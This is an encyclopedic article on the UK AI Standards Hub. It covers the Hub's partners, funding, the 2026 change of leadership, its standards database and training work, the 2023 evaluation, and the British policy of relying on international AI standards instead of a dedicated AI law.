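# The UK AI Standards Hub

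## What the AI Standards Hub is and who runs it

The AI Standards Hub is a British initiative that helps people find, understand and help write technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, launched it in October 2022 with two partners, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). The name refers to both the partnership and its website. The Hub provides information and training and brings people together, but it does not write standards itself or test or certify AI systems. In 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) joined as a partner, and BSI and NPL took over the lead from the Turing.

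### Who writes, measures, certifies and accredits

A technical standard is a published document that sets out terms, requirements, methods or good practice that the members of a recognised body have agreed by consensus. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The bodies that draft and publish standards are called standards development organisations (SDOs). *Shaping tomorrow*, a June 2026 strategy from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists eleven SDOs that matter to the UK in digital technology.

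SDOs differ widely in who can take part and how. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one for each country, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works through national committees in a similar way. Governments drive most of the work of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has more than 900 members from over 60 countries, and in the Internet Engineering Task Force individuals take part as volunteers. BSI is the UK's national standards body, so a British company that wants to change the wording of an ISO standard has to work through a BSI committee, but it can join ETSI in its own name. Newcomers have to learn things like this before they can contribute, and much of the Hub's work is explaining them.

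Drafting is only part of what makes a standard useful. For example, IEC committees write the international safety standard for electric kettles, which limits how hot the handle may become, among other things. BSI represents British views on those committees and publishes the British version of the standard. A laboratory then boils the kettle and measures the handle's temperature.

That reading is of little use if the thermometer is wrong. Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with how uncertain a result is and which reference it traces back to. NPL is the UK's national metrology institute and maintains the country's primary measurement standards. A "standard" here is a reference for a unit such as the degree, not a document. A chain of calibrations links the laboratory's thermometer to one of these references.

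Conformity assessment means checking, by test, inspection or audit, whether something meets a standard. If a kettle passes, a certification body can issue a certificate stating that it meets the standard. The buyer then has to trust the certifier, whose customer is usually the manufacturer. Accreditation addresses this problem by officially recognising that a body doing conformity assessment is competent and impartial. In the UK, UKAS, the national accreditation body appointed by the government, accredits these bodies by examining them rather than the products they assess.

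The same division of labour applies to AI, although measurement is harder because the fairness of an algorithm, unlike temperature, has no agreed unit. Certification has already begun for ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation governs its use or development of AI. *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), a notice from the British Measurement and Testing Association (BMTA), reports that BSI was the first certification body UKAS accredited for this standard. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not the performance of any particular model.

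BSI represents the UK in the organisations that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and another part of BSI sells certification against that standard. UKAS, an outside body, checks the certification business.

### Origin and launch

The Hub came out of the National AI Strategy, a ten-year government plan published in September 2021, and NPL described it as one of the strategy's key outputs. Ministers announced a pilot on 12 January 2022 in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The Turing would lead the pilot, supported by BSI and NPL. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the government's Office for AI backed it. The pilot's main stated purpose was to increase the British contribution to global AI standards, and the announcement linked it to investment and employment "now the UK has left the European Union".

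Before opening the Hub, the partners consulted the people they expected it to serve. According to an article the Hub published at its launch, they held six roundtables with established AI developers, large companies that buy AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts who already worked with standards development organisations. They also surveyed more than 300 people. Most of those consulted thought standards highly relevant to their goals but had very little experience of standardisation. In every group, members had so far given standards less thought than the importance they attached to them would suggest. The survey reached "interested individuals", so it probably understates how unfamiliar British organisations in general were with the subject.

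The AI Standards Hub launched on 12 October 2022, with 108 people attending in person and 916 online. A six-month pilot followed, until March 2023. The Hub organises its work under four pillars: an observatory built around a database of standards, community and collaboration, knowledge and training, and research and analysis.

### What each partner brought

The fullest account of how the partnership worked in its early days is *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), an evaluation of the pilot by the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. The sponsoring department commissioned the study, and the findings on governance come mainly from questionnaires that the department and the three partners filled in about their own collaboration. The study's praise for their teamwork is therefore less reliable than the disagreements it records, which none of the parties had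 much reason to invent.

The Turing contributed its research on AI and its implications for society. As lead partner, it also coordinated the other two and acted as their liaison with the government. BSI contributed its knowledge of how standards are developed and its position as the national standards body. NPL contributed expertise in measurement, including ways to measure how trustworthy an AI system is.

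DCMS sponsored the Hub until DSIT was created in early 2023 and took over. The sponsoring department formed the partnership and then provided strategic direction, links to government policy and introductions abroad. It also paid about £1.3 million in seed funding for the pilot, and the partners added contributions in kind. Officials nevertheless valued the Hub's independence from government, which they thought had helped its credibility at home and abroad.

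Day-to-day coordination relied on a shared messaging channel, regular meetings, and four strands of work covering research, communication, funding and general management. One interviewee and one partner told the evaluators that formal agreements with outside organisations took a long time to sign because of the Hub's complex legal structure. Two partners had to report budget estimates instead of actual spending because the deadlines were too short for their accounting procedures. One suggested remedy was for the department to deal with all three partners directly on monitoring, rather than only through the Turing.

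### The funding problem

Funding was a concern from the start. The partners told Taylor and colleagues that a six-month horizon, with no certainty about what would follow, limited their ability to set long-term goals. This is plausible, since a database of standards loses its value once nobody updates it, and a community of volunteers takes more than six months to build.

DSIT and the partners agreed that the Hub needed a durable source of income but disagreed about where it should come from. DSIT wanted the partners to take full ownership of the Hub and find a range of funders. It argued that this would relieve public budgets at a difficult time and give the Hub more legitimacy, because more kinds of organisation would have a stake in it. The partners wanted DSIT to keep contributing. They had some grounds for this, since DSIT had set the Hub up to serve a national strategy, and several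 of the groups it was meant to help, such as small firms and civil society organisations, are poorly placed to pay for it. DSIT also asked the partners to deal with the risk of underspending the money they already had. Underspending is compatible with needing long-term funding, since an organisation that cannot plan past March may well struggle to spend its budget sensibly before then.

The evaluators recommended that the partners spend the next six months planning for the following two to three years and consider hiring specialist fundraisers. They also warned that charging users would affect the Hub's strategy, because it would have to adjust its work to what paying users wanted. They thought DSIT could reasonably either prepare an orderly exit or become a formal partner and pay part of the cost.

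The £1.3 million covers only the pilot. The Hub continued for more than three years after the pilot, with some form of government support, and its website still named DSIT as a supporter on 1 May 2026. In a June 2026 strategy, DSIT promised to help people overcome barriers to taking part in SDOs through initiatives such as the Hub and a similar network for quantum technology. Neither the website nor the strategy gave a figure for this support.

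### The change of leadership in 2026

UKAS joined the partnership in March 2026. It already worked with BSI and NPL in a separate group, the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, and it brought the one role in the kettle example that the Hub had lacked. BSI, NPL and UKAS are three of the four members of the UK's National Quality Infrastructure, the framework of institutions on which confidence in British products and services rests. (The fourth is the Office for Product Safety and Standards, a government regulator.)

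The Turing withdrew for a different reason. In a notice on the Hub's website, the partners explained that the institute was stepping back as it moved to a new mission, "AI for national resilience". The pressure behind that mission dated from 2025, when Peter Kyle, then science secretary, directed the institute to concentrate on defence. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that at a staff meeting that September, the institute's leaders allegedly told employees that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. If the account is accurate, the Hub was awkwardly placed within the institute, since its research concerned how standards fit into the governance of AI. Ministers were still interested in standards themselves, as the strategy of June 2026 makes clear.

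BSI and NPL now lead the Hub. This comes close to the partner ownership that DSIT had asked for in 2023, although the notice covers leadership but not funding. The new partnership brings together the people who write standards, measure and accredit, which should make it easier to give a company consistent advice from the first draft of a standard through to a certificate. The Hub loses a lead partner whose main business was AI research, including research on AI's social effects. NPL does AI research and has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, but its specialism is technical. The research pillar seems most at risk, and perhaps also the work with civil society.

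The Hub's neutrality may also need more care. During the pilot, the partners credited DSIT with helping to establish the Hub as a commercially neutral initiative. BSI, one of the Hub's two leaders, now sells both standards and certification. This does not mean that BSI will steer users towards its own products, and the presence of NPL and UKAS offers some protection. However, a small firm asking the Hub whether it needs a certificate at all would have reason to prefer advice from an organisation that sells neither.

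The website was already closed on 23 November 2026. Its usual contents had been replaced by the partners' notice, which said the Hub "will reopen soon" but gave no reopening date. The notice is undated. It refers to the arrival of UKAS "in March", and on 1 May the site still listed the Turing as a partner. The site's launch article was available as normal on 25 August, so the site most likely closed between late August and late November.

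By then the Hub had also lost its sponsor, DSIT, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished in July 2026. Three departments took over DSIT's functions, according to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office received AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Science and innovation went to the former Department for Business and Trade, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). An enlarged DCMS took on telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service. The division was still incomplete in September. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported a letter in which ministers conceded that a "small number of policy areas" had not yet been assigned to a department and that some staff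 did not know where they would work.

The fact sheet does not mention the Hub, so its new sponsor has to be inferred. BIST is the most likely, because its predecessor managed the government's relationship with BSI and BIST has inherited the science brief, under which DSIT sponsored NPL. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) also supports this, since its list of public bodies marks those that came from DSIT, and neither NPL nor the Turing is among them. However, the Hub was set up to help carry out national AI strategy, which is now the Cabinet Office's responsibility.

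## The database, training and community work

The Hub reached most of its users through its website, which its partners closed in 2026. The most popular part of the site was a searchable database of AI standards. The partners also ran online courses, workshops, a forum for regulators and, from 2025, an annual summit.

### What the database contained

According to the AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*, people at the partners' pre-launch workshops had trouble finding out which standards existed or were in development. They also struggled to tell which ones applied to their situation, such as their sector or a problem like biased outputs. The partners built the database in response.

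The database covered published standards and those that committees were still drafting. Some entries were "AI-specific", and others were "AI-enabling", meaning that they dealt with subjects such as data and IT governance, which matter for AI but are not unique to it. In its first-year review, the AI Standards Hub counted 212 AI-specific and 142 AI-enabling standards. A company that searched only for titles containing "artificial intelligence" could easily have missed many of the AI-enabling ones. At launch the entries came from 15 standards development organisations (SDOs), including ISO, IEC, ETSI, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

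Each standard had its own page, which gave:

- the issuing body and the responsible committee;
- the stage of development (pre-draft, draft or published);
- the domain, either "horizontal" (for all sectors) or "vertical" (for one sector or use);
- the application area, such as computer vision or robotics;
- the type, such as terminology, processes or performance requirements;
- the topic, such as explainability or privacy;
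- whether the standard was AI-specific or AI-enabling.

The page linked to the SDO's site, where users could buy or download the text. For published standards, the page also showed whether a revision was under way and whether the standard had the legal status of a designated standard in the UK or a harmonised standard in the EU.

Users could search by keyword or filter by any of these categories. They could also filter for drafts open for public comment and for standards that were free to read. Registered users could follow a standard and get an alert when it entered consultation or moved from draft to publication. The consultation alert was probably the most valuable feature for anyone who hoped to influence a standard, since comments have little chance of changing a text after the deadline.

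The database held nearly 300 entries at launch, 346 at the end of the pilot in March 2023, 354 around the Hub's first anniversary and more than 400 in 2025. It grew fastest during the pilot, when the partners added about 50 entries in six months, and grew by only slightly more than that over the next two and a half years.

In an October 2025 copy of the AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database* page, all fifteen entries shown were last updated on 14 April 2025, which suggests a bulk update. An entry left unedited for six months may still be accurate, but a draft can open and close for comment in that time. The partners kept adding to the database. They later created a page for an ETSI draft dated September 2025, and a June 2026 copy of the Hub's listings includes European drafts such as prEN 18228, on AI risk management. It is less clear how often anyone checked the older entries.

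### Looking up a standard for healthcare AI

A company selling hospitals software that looks for signs of disease in medical scans would want to find BS 30440, a British standard for assessing healthcare AI. It could use the domain filter to find sector-specific standards and then narrow the results by topic, or it could search for "healthcare". In the October 2025 copy, BS 30440 was the first entry on the unfiltered list.

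The company would learn from the entry that BSI had published the standard and that a BSI committee, CH/304, was responsible for it. The link would take the company to BSI's website, where BSI lists the standard as "Current". The standard's full title is *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare. Specification*. It is 34 pages long and priced at £272 on BSI's shop page, which also shows a lower price of £136.

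The entry for BS 30440 included only a summary, not the text of the standard. The summary described it as setting requirements for the development of healthcare AI products, but the scope on BSI's shop page refers to requirements for evaluating that development. A company that relied on the summary might expect a design manual rather than a list of what an auditor will check.

To find out what compliance involves, the company would have to buy BS 30440 or look elsewhere. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) gave an overview shortly before the standard was published. BS 30440 sets 18 criteria covering a product's inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. Each criterion consists of clauses that an auditor can check. The company documents its evidence, and an external auditor decides whether the evidence is good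 enough. Hospitals can require a certificate from their suppliers, but the company would have to ask its own customers whether they do.

The company also could not learn from the entry whether the standard was good or sufficient for its purposes. Diagnostic software will often count as a medical device, and Sujan and colleagues note that BS 30440 overlaps with medical device regulations and with the health service's clinical safety standards. It replaces none of them. The standard also assumes that a supplier knows how its AI model was designed or can find out from the developer. A company that builds its product on another firm's large language model may be unable to do either. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that such a supplier would not comply unless it could design an "assurance wrapper" around the model, and that the standard does not yet address this. The gap matters more now than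 in 2023 because many more products use such models. In October 2025 the panel responsible for the standard had no work in progress, according to BSI's *Validation framework for the use of AI in Healthcare* page.

The Hub had hoped that users would supply some of the missing judgement. Registered members could comment on a standard, review it, or mark that they had used it or helped to write it, but none of the fifteen entries in the October 2025 copy had any replies. The descriptions could not supply that judgement either, because at least some seem to have come from the publisher. For example, the AI Standards Hub's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence. Guide* (2023) page covers a risk-management guide that would also interest the scan company. Its summary opens with the question "What is BS AAMI 34971 about", which is how BSI begins the descriptions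 on its own product pages.

The Hub offered the company some help outside the database. On 13 June 2023 it held a free one-hour webinar, *Introducing BS 30440 Validation Framework for the Use of AI in Healthcare*, where suppliers and hospitals could question the experts who wrote the standard. Those who registered also received a recording. The standard came out six weeks later, so nobody at the webinar could ask about experience of using it.

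### The larger ITU database

In 2025 the ITU opened a larger database, the AI Standards Exchange Database, with the Hub, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force as partners. The World Standards Cooperation, an alliance of IEC, ISO and the ITU, had proposed it in October 2024 in response to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement that called for better sharing of information about AI standards.

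The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reported that the exchange covered more than 700 standards and technical reports by July 2025. By June 2026 the page for the ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* gave a total of more than 870, roughly twice the Hub's last known figure. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the ITU counts technical reports and the Hub counts many standards that are not specifically about AI. The ITU also sorts its entries differently, by industry, use and the human activity that the AI system automates.

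The Hub's own database still offers some information that the ITU's lacks, mostly for British and European users. In 2025 the ITU's entries came from IEC, ISO, IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the ITU itself. They did not include standards published by BSI alone, so the scan company would probably not have found BS 30440 there. The ITU has since invited other standards bodies to add their work. The Hub also listed European drafts, recorded whether a standard had legal status in the UK or the EU, and highlighted drafts open for comment on BSI's website. Some of its entries named the relevant UK committee.

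The ITU's database is the better place to start for someone who only wants to know what the international bodies have published on AI. The Hub's partnership has uncertain funding, so maintaining a second list of the same documents is hard to justify. When the Hub's website reopens, the partners could take the international entries from the ITU and spend their time on the British and European information.

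### Training and workshops

A database is of limited use to people who do not know how standards work. Interviewees in Taylor and colleagues' 2023 evaluation of the pilot called the standards system "impenetrable" to outsiders. One, from a civil society organisation, complained that standards bodies gave newcomers no induction and expected them to cope with "very boring documents". This interviewee thought training let people do more at meetings than turn up and vote.

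The Hub published seven e-learning modules during the pilot, ranging from an introduction to standards to specialised courses on AI assurance, assessing and reducing bias, and machine learning for metrology. Private-sector respondents to the evaluation's survey said training was the activity that interested them most. Users asked for more practical help, including guidance for particular sectors and a way to try out individual standards and compare experiences.

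Many of the live events dealt with trustworthy AI, a theme the partners chose after consulting more than 100 people. Nearly 500 people watched a webinar on European standards and the EU's AI Act, either live or recorded. The Turing reported 801 live attendees at 13 events during the pilot. This total cannot include the whole launch audience, which alone was larger than 801.

Some workshops were meant to contribute directly to draft standards. One collected views for ISO and IEC work on transparent and explainable AI. Another brought certification bodies together to discuss ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, before it was published. BSI also tried to get newcomers to comment on drafts through its national AI committee, ART/1. Taylor and colleagues found that the joint workshops with certification bodies brought participants into the process earlier than usual, when drafts are easier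 to change.

### Regulators, research and the summits

The Hub's community work also included the AI Standards Forum for UK Regulators, which met three times during the pilot. In two roundtables and a survey, regulators had told the partners that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. Participation in the forum rose from 21 people to 71, who came from 25 regulatory bodies, and by the Hub's first anniversary the forum reached more than 30 bodies. Regulators are a sensible audience for a small organisation because a regulator can influence every company it supervises by referring to a standard in its guidance.

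During the pilot, the Hub produced 16 blog posts and two research reports on strategic questions about AI. The posts introduced individual standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on managing the risks of AI, and explained regulatory developments in the UK and abroad. By the end of the pilot, the website's libraries also held 98 policy documents and 71 research publications by other organisations. Survey respondents most wanted further research on how standards relate to regulation and other ways of governing AI.

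The AI Standards Hub aimed its summits at an international audience. It held the first in London and online on 17 and 18 March 2025, on the role of standards in AI governance. It organised the second, held in Glasgow and online on 16 and 17 March 2026, with partners including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN human rights office. The second summit focused on putting standards, measurement and assurance into practice. AI assurance means producing and communicating evidence that an AI system or its developer meets stated expectations. People could attend in person only by invitation, but anyone could watch online.

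At the Glasgow sessions, a healthcare panel discussed how standards could support the safe use of AI in clinical settings, the subject of BS 30440. A workshop looked at obstacles to applying ETSI's new AI security standard in critical infrastructure such as energy networks. In another session, assurance firms, AI developers and organisations that use AI gave evidence about the gap between what people expect of assurance and what happens in practice.

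One speaker, the OECD economist Luis Aranda, argued that standards describe "what good looks like" but not how to measure it, according to White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. NPL's measurement work is meant to help fill this gap.

The choice of Glasgow also partly addressed a problem the partners had found during the pilot, that interest in the Hub was concentrated around London. One proposed solution was to hold events in other cities. The pilot had held 13 events in six months, but by June 2026 the Hub's *Events* page listed no upcoming events. The three most recent past events were the Glasgow summit, a UK digital standards summit and a consultation session on the ETSI draft in November 2025.

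### The 2023 evaluation

Taylor and colleagues judged the pilot "widely successful" in their evaluation, but the evidence for this is thin, especially about the Hub's users. DSIT, the Hub's funder, conducted the interviews and the user survey itself. The evaluators analysed the results along with monitoring reports, questionnaires from DSIT and the partners, and other material.

The survey ran from 15 February to 15 March 2023 and received 29 replies, or 3.34% of the 869 user accounts. DSIT also interviewed 16 people who had taken part in the Hub's activities. Taylor and colleagues warn that a few different answers can change the survey's percentages substantially, and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

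Respondents rated a series of statements from 1 to 10. The evaluators counted scores of 6 to 10 as positive, 5 as neutral and 1 to 4 as negative. This is generous, because a 6 counts the same as a 10. Of the 25 people who answered, 17 (68%) were positive about whether the Hub was helping the British AI community to influence and engage in standards development. They were not a random sample of users, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 83%.

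The evaluators report that 82.4% of respondents thought the Hub a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. They do not say how many people answered, but the survey had no more than 29 replies, and within that limit only 14 out of 17 rounds to 82.4%. The results on international influence seem to contain an editing error. The same statement appears twice, once with 67% of 24 people positive and once with 56% of 25. The questionnaire had separate items on the UK's influence over standards, market behaviour and policy, so one result probably belongs to a different item.

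The interviews are more informative than the scores because they show what people used the Hub for. Interviewees described it as a signposting tool and valued being able to sort the database and see how far a standard had progressed. Most respondents started with a limited or partial understanding of technical standards, so the Hub was reaching at least some of the newcomers it was meant for. The partners themselves identified weaknesses, including limited involvement by civil society and difficulty turning discussions into collaboration.

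A second evaluation of the Hub may exist, but none appears to be public. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, records a £49,860 contract concerning the Hub, awarded to the consultancy Europe Economics for work from 26 August 2025 to 27 February 2026. The notice lists the Hub's aims in almost the same words as the 2023 evaluation but does not state what the consultancy was to do.

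### Has the Hub changed any standards?

The figures from the pilot mostly measure activity. The website had about 15,100 visitors, who made more than 6,000 searches of the database. By the first anniversary, the Hub had more than 1,500 registered members. These figures are respectable for such a specialised subject and show that people were interested in what the Hub offered, but not whether they went on to join committees, change drafts or adopt standards, which was the purpose of the pilot.

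The pilot figure closest to a measure of participation in standards development is the 793 times users clicked through from the Hub to drafts on BSI's website. Some may have submitted comments, but Taylor and colleagues do not report how many did, or whether any committee accepted their suggestions. Most interviewees said they had no way to judge the Hub's effect on the adoption of standards. The partners were interested in better measures, such as the percentage increase in British participation, and the evaluators recommended setting targets.

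The best-documented attempt to influence a draft came later and concerned ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI systems. ETSI turned the principles of a British code of practice into a technical specification, published in 2025, and then put a version of it through the process for becoming a full European standard. During that process, on 6 November 2025, the Hub hosted a 90-minute online consultation. According to the Hub's event page, *ETSI EN 304 223 (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, participants had to read the documents beforehand, and the organisers planned to use live polls and questions to collect views on definitions, gaps and how feasible the requirements were.

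Issy Hall, the DSIT official who introduced the draft, later wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the session "facilitated commenting on the draft EN". An update to the post records that ETSI has since adopted the standard. Hall does not identify any comment that reached ETSI or any wording that changed because of one. Large changes were unlikely at that stage, since the draft built on a specification ETSI had already published and the process was due to end in December. One of the session's stated aims was to inform future versions and extra guidance. In its June 2026 strategy, DSIT credited the British influence on the standard to its own work and that of the National Cyber Security Centre, without mentioning the Hub.

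## The case for international standards in place of national AI rules

The Hub's work matters more in Britain than it would in a country with a detailed AI law, because the government decided in 2023 not to pass one. It has relied partly on technical standards to tell companies what responsible use of AI involves.

### The 2023 white paper

The Conservative government set out this policy in March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It named five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators would interpret the principles for their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, would work out what fairness meant for diagnostic software. The principles were non-statutory, so regulators had no new powers to enforce them and no legal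 duty to apply them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* called the approach considerably more "light touch" than the EU's AI Act.

A principle such as fairness gives engineers little practical guidance, so ministers wanted regulators to point companies to three layers of standards. The first would cover general subjects, such as risk management, and apply to almost any AI system. The second would cover particular issues, such as bias or transparency, and the third would cover particular sectors. For example, a company selling scan-reading software to hospitals might follow ISO/IEC 42001 for its overall management of AI, an ISO/IEC specification on treating unwanted bias, and BS 30440 for healthcare.

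Standards replace only AI-specific law under this policy. Companies must still obey data protection, equality and consumer law, and any rules for their sector. However, enforcement of these laws is split among many regulators. Computer Weekly reported from a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that at least 13 regulators have remits relating to AI and that none is dedicated to it.

### What the Burnham government says

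The policy has survived a change of party and a change of prime minister. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but no AI bill followed. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and in September his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration (Narayan, 2026). In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone" (Narayan, 2026).

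The same day, ministers announced that they would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. These might include ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Within days the government tabled a new clause that went further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms.

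On 30 November Burnham told MPs that agreement on international principles should come before a general AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and that the government has set no timetable for a bill. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. His main reason was that Britain might lose access to those models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*. Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

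These statements are hard to reconcile, because a government that wants powers to inspect foreign AI companies has accepted, at least in principle, that a national law can apply to them. Breese (2026) had already described ministers in October as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Two parliamentary committees want legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called existing law "patchy and confused" and recommended a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

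Ministers also use the word "standards" loosely. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would publish details of "new international standards" for discussion at the G20. These would be proposals from a British government body, not consensus documents from ISO or IEC. AISI was more careful in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), where it said it hoped to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards" and was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

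The case for relying on formal international standards depends on four claims:

- standards can express what good AI practice requires;
- shared standards spare companies from conflicting national rules;
- Britain can influence what the standards contain;
- companies will follow them without a legal duty.

### Technique and values

Standards work well where experts can agree on a method. A standard can define terms, specify how to test a system and list the records a developer should keep. Much of good AI practice can be set out this way, and a committee of engineers is better placed than a parliament to do it.

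Other choices depend on values. Suppose the scan company's software detects 90% of disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. In one group 100 people have the disease, and in the other only 20 do. An alert is then correct half the time in the first group (90 out of 180) but about 16% of the time in the second (18 out of 116). If the company adjusts the software so that alerts are equally reliable in both groups, the error rates will differ. Engineers can measure both the error rates and the reliability of alerts, but they can't determine by measurement which should be equal for the software to be fair.

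Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made a broader version of this objection in a 2021 analysis of the draft EU AI Act. They argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and are hard for the public to hold to account. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide which risks society should accept.

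Defenders of standards can reply that a standard could require a company to measure both kinds of fairness, explain which it has favoured and publish the results, leaving the choice between them to a regulator or customer. White reported that Florian Ostmann of the London School of Economics, speaking at the Hub's 2026 summit, defended standards as a complement to regulation that can perform "functions that regulation can't perform". This is a good argument for having standards, but it depends on somebody else setting the limits.

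The standards bodies have accepted part of the criticism. At a July 2025 panel, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill called for a move from a purely technical approach to a multidisciplinary one, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). At a summit in Seoul that December, ISO, IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement, committing to take social effects and human rights into account in AI standards and to include more kinds of people in the work. The statement may change who sits on committees and what they discuss, but it does not give the committees a mandate to decide how many missed diagnoses are acceptable.

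### Conflicting rules and the EU

A company that sells AI in 20 countries would rather meet one set of requirements than 20. Peter Cihon argued in 2019 that international AI standards could spread good practice across borders and build trust between states and developers. Trade law also supports using them, since members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. According to White, Sara Rendtorff-Smith of the OECD warned at the Hub's summit that fragmented rules would raise compliance costs and create barriers to using AI across borders.

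The EU, Britain's largest trading partner, is writing its own standards, which complicates the case for international ones. Its AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or in some medical devices. The European Commission has asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft standards that turn those requirements into technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. If a provider follows it, regulators must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

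British law has an equivalent to the EU's harmonised standard, called a designated standard, for products such as toys and machinery. Ministers can designate a standard only as a way to meet a legal requirement, so they could not designate one for the white paper's five principles, which nobody has a legal duty to follow. A company that follows an AI standard in Britain may impress its customers and its regulator, but it does not gain the legal certainty that a harmonised standard offers in the EU.

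ISO/IEC 42001 is also not enough for exporters to meet the AI Act's requirements. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act's requirements concern the risks that a particular system poses to people. CEN and CENELEC have therefore been drafting a separate standard for the quality management system that the Act requires, and a British exporter may need to follow both standards.

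The EU route has its own problem, because a law that depends on standards can be delayed by the slow committees that write them. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but the standards were not ready in time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date to their availability, with final deadlines of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. At the March 2026 summit, White reported, some EU organisations were arguing that they could not comply effectively without the standards they had been promised.

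Britain has some influence over the European texts. BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can help draft them, and the European committees sometimes adopt ISO documents unchanged. However, BSI has no say in what the Commission asks for or which standards it gives legal effect. American companies face another set of documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as well as differing state laws.

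International standards therefore reduce the number of conflicting rules but do not eliminate them. This weaker argument is still useful to the government, because a separate British rulebook would give exporters another set of requirements to meet unless Parliament based it closely on international or European standards.

### British influence on the texts

ISO and IEC write most of their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, set up in 2017. The American national standards body runs its secretariat. Britain takes part through BSI and has the same formal vote as any other participating country. ISO also lists "liaison" organisations, which can see the committee's documents and contribute to its work but cannot vote. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and a European association for small businesses.

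An international standard usually takes about three years, with most of the work in the drafting, and committee members' employers generally pay for their time. A large technology company can assign staff to several committees at once, while a charity or a ten-person company may struggle to follow one. Formal equality between countries does little to correct this, because each country's delegation depends on who can afford to volunteer. The Hub's training and workshops were meant to help, but they could not cover the cost of anyone's time.

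The slow pace of standards-making is also a particular problem for AI, because models can change substantially several times while a committee prepares one document. Gill told the 2025 panel that the typical standards cycle was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch. David Bell, BSI's director of standards policy, similarly told the Hub's summit that "the way we work going forward has got to change", White reported.

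The British government has had one clear success, the ETSI standard on AI security. This suggests that Britain can shape standards when the state does much of the work itself. The standard is weaker evidence for the Hub's premise that a larger and better-informed community of volunteers will increase British influence.

A standard on keeping records or assigning responsibility can stay useful for years, which makes it less important that standards are slow to develop. A standard on testing a frontier model might be out of date before publication, so AISI's plan to develop best practice first and leave formal standards until later makes sense.

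### Compliance without a legal duty

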